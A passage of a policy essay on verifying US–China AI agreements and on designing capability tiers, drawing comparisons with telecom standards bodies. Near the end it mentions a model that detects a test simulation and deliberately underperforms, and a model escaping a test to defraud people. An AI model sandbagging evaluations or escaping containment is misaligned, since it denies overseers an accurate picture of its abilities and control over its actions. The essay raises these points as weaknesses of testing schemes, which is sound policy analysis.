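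An inspector could not test a goal such as "Neither country will train dangerous models in secret". A commitment that can be checked has to name the activity, the quantity, the place and the period. A government might declare, for example, that no listed data centre used more than 10^26 operations on one training run between January and June. An inspector could then compare the declaration with the number of chips at each site, the electricity they drew and the records of what they ran.

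This more precise claim covers less than the goal did. A company could stay under 10^26 operations and still train a dangerous model, as Anthropic's disclosure about its own models suggests. The declaration also covers only listed data centres, so the other country would need some way to find unlisted ones.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary.

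*Oversight* can use familiar methods from arms control and auditing, such as site visits, interviews and inspection of records, and needs little new technology. But an inspector who can see enough to judge a training run may also see how the company trains its models, and each country suspects the other of wanting that information.

*Proof* would let a developer demonstrate something about its work while revealing less of it. It relies partly on a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a much larger file. Changing the file changes the code, so an inspector who keeps only the code can later check whether the file has changed. The paper on fingerprinting applies this idea to the data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips.

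Suppose that a developer fingerprints every segment of a training run, and an inspector later picks segments at random and has a computer repeat them. If the developer falsified a fraction *f* of the segments and the inspector checks *n* of them, then:

*chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. The method is therefore good at exposing a large deception, such as a different training run disguised as the declared one, but it cannot detect a second cluster whose work the developer never recorded.

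*Infrastructure* means building the checks into chips and data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, describes a scheme that would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. The two countries would also create a separate data centre, verified by both, to run computations without exposing either side's secrets. In principle, this site could run one country's hidden test questions on the other's unreleased model and report only the score.

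Both countries would have to trust the equipment, however. Chinese officials might suspect a back door in equipment from American chip designers, and American officials might suspect one in Chinese equipment. Features built into American chips would also cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing if China replaces those chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 had been scarce as China tried to develop its own chips.

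### How small could a secret cluster be?

Much of this research focuses on computing power because frontier AI needs a great deal of it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, either by controlling where chips go or by changing their design.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites an analysis which found that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cautions that this rests on one study, which did not establish the smallest facility anyone could detect. But suppose that a cluster just below that size did escape notice. At 40% of its maximum speed, it would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second:

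- A run of 10^26 operations would take 289 days.
- If better methods cut the requirement sixfold, the same ability would take 48 days.

Detection at that scale would thus help against the largest secret training runs today but might help much less a year later. A country could also split the work among several small sites, though moving data between them would slow the training.

### Precedents and their limits

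Shih and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI with three existing inspection systems in more detail. Nuclear inspections show that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but that regime took decades to build and still has gaps. The chemical weapons treaty controls both weapons and their ingredients, much as an AI agreement might control chips. Financial regulators get banks to check their customers, and cloud providers could do the same for people who rent computing power, but a developer with its own data centre would have no such intermediary.

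An AI agreement would also need a penalty for cheating. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring. Such a deal is plausible if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to bring a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would bring decisive power, a government has a strong reason to cheat.

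Simple arithmetic shows how strong. Let *G* be what a government gains from an undetected secret run, *L* what it loses if others detect the run, and *d* the chance of detection. Cheating pays, on average, when:

*(1 − d) × G > d × L*

If a violation has a 90% chance of being detected, it is worthwhile only when the gain from going undetected is more than nine times the loss from being caught. That would deter a government seeking a slightly better chatbot, but perhaps not one that expected lasting military superiority. Better detection and a heavier penalty would both help, but *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify what should follow a violation or work out how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

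Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that identifying practical arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools in ways both would trust. Joint development would itself be a modest form of technical cooperation, and would not require the countries to agree on a limit first.

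The Shenzhen understanding would be especially hard to verify. The Oxford study predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A large data centre is easier to monitor because it stays in one place and draws a lot of electricity, whereas a software update could make a drone autonomous without changing its appearance. Even if each government intends to keep a human involved, the other has no obvious way to confirm it.

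### A first step, or a substitute for limits?

Supporters of the incident channel see it as a start. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) acknowledges that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement, and argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis forces them to. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Officials who classify incidents together might go on to compare the tests that should have predicted those incidents.

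*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes its more limited hope, "AI safety in parallel", as modest and pragmatic. The phrase suggests that each country would run its own safety effort, with no common authority. This could still improve safety if each country learned from the other's mistakes, but developers would face different capability tiers in each country.

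Sceptics can point to Washington's other actions at the time. Trump approved the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration tightened controls on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had urged the two presidents to use their September meeting to buy time for safety research by pacing frontier development, and to issue a joint statement. The presidents did neither. Agreeing to report incidents is a much smaller commitment than accepting limits on development, since a report slows nobody's research and comes after something has gone wrong.

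A channel can also fail when governments most need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow had more success in 1963, when they set up a hotline and, within months, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the hotline may have had little to do with the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments into wanting the two measures.

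So far, the evidence on limits favours the sceptics. The case for later technical work is still open, because governments that refuse a ceiling on AI development may still want to know how their counterparts define a serious incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreed definition of a reportable incident, or a test that both countries had run on the same model, would be much stronger evidence of progress than another promise to talk.

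## Where the telecom and AI cases match and where they differ

3GPP has managed without inspectors or fines partly because a phone maker that ignores the shared specification mostly hurts itself. Countries could not rely on the same self-interest to enforce agreed limits on AI, because a developer might win customers by breaking them.

### Coordination and collaboration

The political scientist Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, divides international arrangements much as Cihon later divided standards. States need *coordination* when they all want to avoid some outcome but disagree about the best alternative. They need *collaboration* when each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been.

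Choosing a common radio standard is close to the first situation. Suppose European and American operators each pick a 3G technology. In this invented example, Europe's result is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | America picks W-CDMA | America picks cdma2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe picks W-CDMA | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Europe picks cdma2000 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each side wants the other to give way. But once both have picked W-CDMA, leaving would lower America's payoff from 3 to 2, so it stays.

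This works only if a shared technology is worth more than the cost of giving way. In 1999 it often wasn't, because a cdmaOne operator would have had to build a new network to adopt W-CDMA. If such costs reduced the value of giving way from 3 to 1 for each side, both would keep their own technology, as they did. LTE used neither side's old chip rate, so switching cost less and most operators eventually joined.

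Keeping a common limit on AI is closer to the second situation:

| | Country B keeps the limit | Country B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Country A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Country A breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because A gains a point by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 2 each, although they could each have had 3 by keeping to it.

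According to Stein, a party that leaves a common standard immediately harms itself, even if nobody retaliates, while a party that secretly breaks a limit suffers only if others find out and respond.

Coordination can still involve a hard fight over who benefits. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), concludes that the relative power of states explains the rules for telecommunications and radio spectrum better than their need to solve a common problem. Many possible rules would have left everyone better off than no rules, and the stronger states had more say in which to adopt. States formed no regime for radio broadcasting or satellite remote sensing, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. In frontier AI, power is also lopsided and states also disagree on basic principles.

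A prisoner's dilemma is also a problem only for the parties in it. Companies that fix prices, for example, escape one at their customers' expense. A competition regulator might see a pact among AI companies to slow down in a similar way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that even sharing safety information directly could expose American developers to antitrust action.

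### Would each side hold if it were sure of the other?

On a more hopeful view, breaking an AI limit is dangerous for the country that breaks it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing ahead alone only 3, with the other numbers unchanged. Each country then prefers to keep the limit if the other does, but to break it if the other breaks it. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*.

Stein's later book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) gives the extradition of criminals as an example. Some governments will hand over fugitives on an informal promise of reciprocity, while others want a treaty first. The governments already want the same result, so the treaty only gives them confidence that the others will reciprocate.

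How much confidence a country needs depends on what it risks. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps the limit, keeping it is the better choice when:

*4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)*

That is true when *p* is above 50%. But if being the only country to hold back would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed 87.5%, even though both countries still like mutual restraint best.

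For AI limits to be an assurance problem, each government would have to prefer shared restraint to a lead of its own, and know that the other does too. Each would also have to be able to restrain its own companies. The evidence on preferences is mixed. Anthropic's conditional promise to match careful competitors fits an assurance game, but President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, for fear of losing American leadership, fits a prisoner's dilemma better. A serious accident could change these preferences, but it might come too late or be too large to learn from.

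Repetition might sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and never keeps it again after that. With the numbers in the second table, a side that breaks the limit gains one point now and loses one in every later round. Keeping the limit is then at least as good as breaking it if the chance of another round is always at least 50% and the other side would notice a violation. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) accepts that states can cooperate tacitly as well as through negotiation and institutions. Stein doubts that repetition is enough in international politics, because the stakes are high and states fear for their survival. That doubt applies most strongly to a government that expects AI to bring a decisive lead, since it would not expect a next round on equal terms.

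The two countries may have different incentives. One might break a limit whatever the other does, while the other would keep it if reassured. Stein expects agreements in such cases to place different obligations on each party, restraining one and reassuring the other. A single worldwide tier with identical duties might then be the wrong design.

### Who sets, who tests, what follows

| Case | Who sets the level | Who tests | What follows |
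|---|---|---|---|
| 5G radio designs | States, through the ITU | The proponent, then independent groups | Official status, or more time to qualify |
| Phones | 3GPP | Recognised laboratories, including some makers' own | Operators can refuse uncertified phones |
| Companies' AI frameworks | Each developer | Mostly the developer | Safeguards or delay, as the developer decides |
| AI laws based on compute | Legislators | The developer counts its own operations | Duties to report, and in some cases to reduce risk |
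| Joint government AI tests | Nobody | Government institutes | Nothing for the developer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National members of ISO and IEC | Outside auditors | A certificate for the company, whatever its models can do |
| Talks between the US and China | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No agreed consequence |

In telecoms, different organisations set the ITU's requirements, test the phones and decide whether to connect them. Companies have influence at every step, but no maker controls all three for its own product. The AI arrangements either leave all three steps mainly to the developer or lack one of them. The institutes have no agreed level to test against, and the compute laws set a level without measuring ability.

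### A minimum and a trigger

The ITU's requirements are minimums that a design must meet, whereas an AI capability threshold triggers extra duties for the developer of any model that reaches it, so the two need different kinds of proof.

An engineer needs only one working configuration to show that a telecom design meets a minimum requirement. 5G met its peak data rate requirement this way, in a configuration that few customers will ever use. But a tester trying to show that an AI model stays below a capability threshold has to rule out every reasonable combination of instructions, tools and computing power that might take the model over it, which no finite set of tests can do completely.

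Researchers disagree about who should carry this burden. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two positions. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. This holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. He also argues that a model that passes may still be harmless, since a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He therefore wants tests realistic enough to justify a pause if a model passes them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, though they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

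A tier could set both a capability threshold and a minimum standard for safeguards. Developers whose models crossed the threshold would need safeguards that met the standard, such as withstanding a team of expert attackers for two weeks. Developers would want to pass the safeguard test, so telecom methods would suit it much better than the capability test.

### A changing product and a secret test

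A laboratory can certify a phone model because later units leave the factory nearly identical. Ball notes that AI developers change their models' weights almost weekly, and argues for regulating the company instead of the model. This approach would also cover models a company uses only internally. But an audit of the company can't establish what a particular model can do, so a capability tier would still require testing the model.

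Secrecy affects the standard as well as the test. 3GPP publishes its limits and test code, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that setting a good compute threshold may require knowing how efficient the newest training methods are. If one laboratory found a method ten times as efficient, telling an international regulator could alert rivals. Regulators could partly avoid this by estimating efficiency from a model's training compute and benchmark scores, without seeing the method. They could also copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which restricts sensitive national intelligence to a few staff bound by confidentiality agreements. Trager and colleagues still expect states to withhold some useful information.

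AI levels also need revising much sooner. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would update compute thresholds every couple of months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a quarter in that time. The lowest thresholds for regulation in proposed international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. In telecom, by contrast, Ericsson and Qualcomm nearly derailed 3G over chip rates that differed by only 4%.

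The two cases also differ in when sanctions can take effect. An operator can refuse a phone before it disturbs the network, but an AI model can cause harm during internal testing, or after a thief copies it, before any customer can refuse it.

### What AI governance could borrow

Dated releases with a public change log would be the simplest telecom practice to adopt for AI capability tiers. Unlike 3GPP's releases, each edition of the tiers would need an expiry date, set soon after publication.

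The ITU's practice of separating performance from method would also help with AI tiers. A tier could specify an ability, such as breaking into a typical company's network unaided, and leave testers free to improve how they measure it. Developers could likewise choose their own safeguards, as long as these worked. Someone would still have to define a typical network, and that definition could change which tier a model falls into.

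Several independent groups could test each model and publish their conclusions separately, as the ITU's evaluators did. The evaluators' disagreement about Nufront's radio technology was itself useful information. Security rules may make this harder for AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that government institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so other governments would have to accept their results. They also describe a proposal to leave routine benchmarks to accredited private testers and reserve tests of critical risks for public bodies with security clearance.

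Before using a test, an institute could validate it as 3GPP does. A human expert would complete every task, and two laboratories would check that they got similar scores from the same reference model. This would catch many faulty tests, but it would not show whether a new model was hiding its ability.

The hardest part of the telecom model to reproduce is buyers who refuse untested products, because AI developers can reach the public directly. The nearest equivalent may be companies that rent out computing power. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbidding them to serve unlicensed AI developers. This would make a developer's licence commercially valuable, but it would put less pressure on developers that own their data centres, since they don't need to rent computing power.

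### Certify countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license its own developers under common minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether that country's laws and regulators were adequate. Countries without the necessary expertise could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. National regulators would inspect the leading laboratories, so foreign inspectors would not see most trade secrets.

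Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones by banning imports of their products that relied on AI, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. In the stronger version, a country would have to put these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. The bans would then be enforced by default, and a government would need to make a political effort to avoid enforcing them. In the second payoff table, a trade loss worth more than one point would remove the gain from being the only country to break the limit.

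There are precedents for pressing countries to meet international standards. The United States can bar another country's airlines if that country's oversight falls below the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The rise is good evidence that countries will change their laws under pressure, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

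They also acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, and that if one important market left, others could follow. AI is also difficult to trace. An airliner's registration is painted on its side, but a customs officer inspecting a pump can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The scheme covers only civilian AI. Smaller countries would also find it very expensive to shut out the United States or China.

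### License private regulators

Ball proposes a system under domestic American law in which a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

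Of the main alternatives, this approach most resembles phone certification, where GCF and PTCRB are also private schemes that makers join for a commercial benefit. Competition between certifying bodies might encourage better and cheaper testing, but it could also attract developers to the most lenient body. To counter this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid bodies known for lax audits.

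The threat to revoke a private body's licence might be hard to carry out. If most large developers used the same body, revocation would expose them all to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The ITU similarly backed down from enforcing its patent deadline when doing so would have hurt every operator. Ball also recognises that the private bodies would need experts from the industry they regulate, and suggests limiting the number of these experts and their financial interests.

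The legal protection that makes certification attractive covers only part of the danger. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people. The protection would also matter less in countries where liability lawsuits are rare. Ball sees no current path to global AI governance, but thinks private bodies could work across borders more easily than governments can. Competing bodies could still set different levels, and the proposal doesn't require a common tier.

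### Agree on a conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that would allow development to continue as long as it passed inspection. Government AI institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. They would test every model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the work. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. Ideally the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

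This comes closest to a real limit, because a bad result would stop development. It would also let the institutes set the threshold, run the tests and judge the risk, and no telecom body has all three powers. That might allow quick decisions, but developers and rival governments would have no separate body to correct a biased decision.

The treaty also depends on tests that don't yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Institutes that insisted on certainty might have to pause every advanced model, while a looser standard could let a dangerous one through. The treaty's supporters accept that governments may not agree to it until the public has seen concrete harm.

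### A cyber tier, from requirement to consequence

Suppose that governments agreed on a tier called Cyber 2027, to last six months. It might work as follows.

1. **Requirement.** A model belongs in the tier if it can break into a typical company's network, without human help, in at least one attempt in ten.
2. **Test.** Developers and government institutes build a simulated network, fix the tools and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. A human expert first completes the attack to prove that it is possible. An institute then runs the model 29 times, and a single success puts it in the tier. Specialists also get two weeks to raise its success rate to one in ten with any tools they like.
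3. **Consequence.** A developer with a model in the tier must protect it against theft and offer it only to vetted customers until its safeguards have withstood a team of hired attackers. Data centres and large customers refuse models that have no test certificate.

The requirement leads to 29 attempts because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). The rule is deliberately cautious, and even a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 25% chance of being placed in the tier.

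The first dispute would be over the tier's threshold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded more than one time in ten on a similar network in spring 2026, so the leading American developers would probably be in the tier on its first day, while some of their competitors would not. The leaders would have reason to ask for a harder attack, and companies just below the threshold would have reason to keep the current one. Technical arguments could not fully settle the dispute.

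The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model performs as well as it can. A model that detected the simulation and deliberately underperformed could fail all 29 attempts, and running 290 would not help. The specialists might notice, but they can't be sure of finding every hidden ability in two weeks.

Testing across borders would be harder still. A Chinese developer would have to give a foreign institute access to an unreleased model, or the US government would have to accept a Chinese institute's result. Testing in a data centre that both countries had verified might solve this problem, but this is still only a proposal.

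The governments would need a new edition after six months. If they failed to agree on one and the old edition stayed in force, it would no longer fit the newest models. They could decide in advance to count every new frontier model as being in the tier until they agreed. Developers would then want a quick agreement, but anyone who preferred delay could get it by blocking the agreement.

The consequence would be weakest in the cases that might be most dangerous. If a model passed by mistake and its developer published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. If the developer instead used the model only internally, in its own data centres, no customer or supplier could refuse it. Only the national regulator could then intervene, and its government might want the model for military use.
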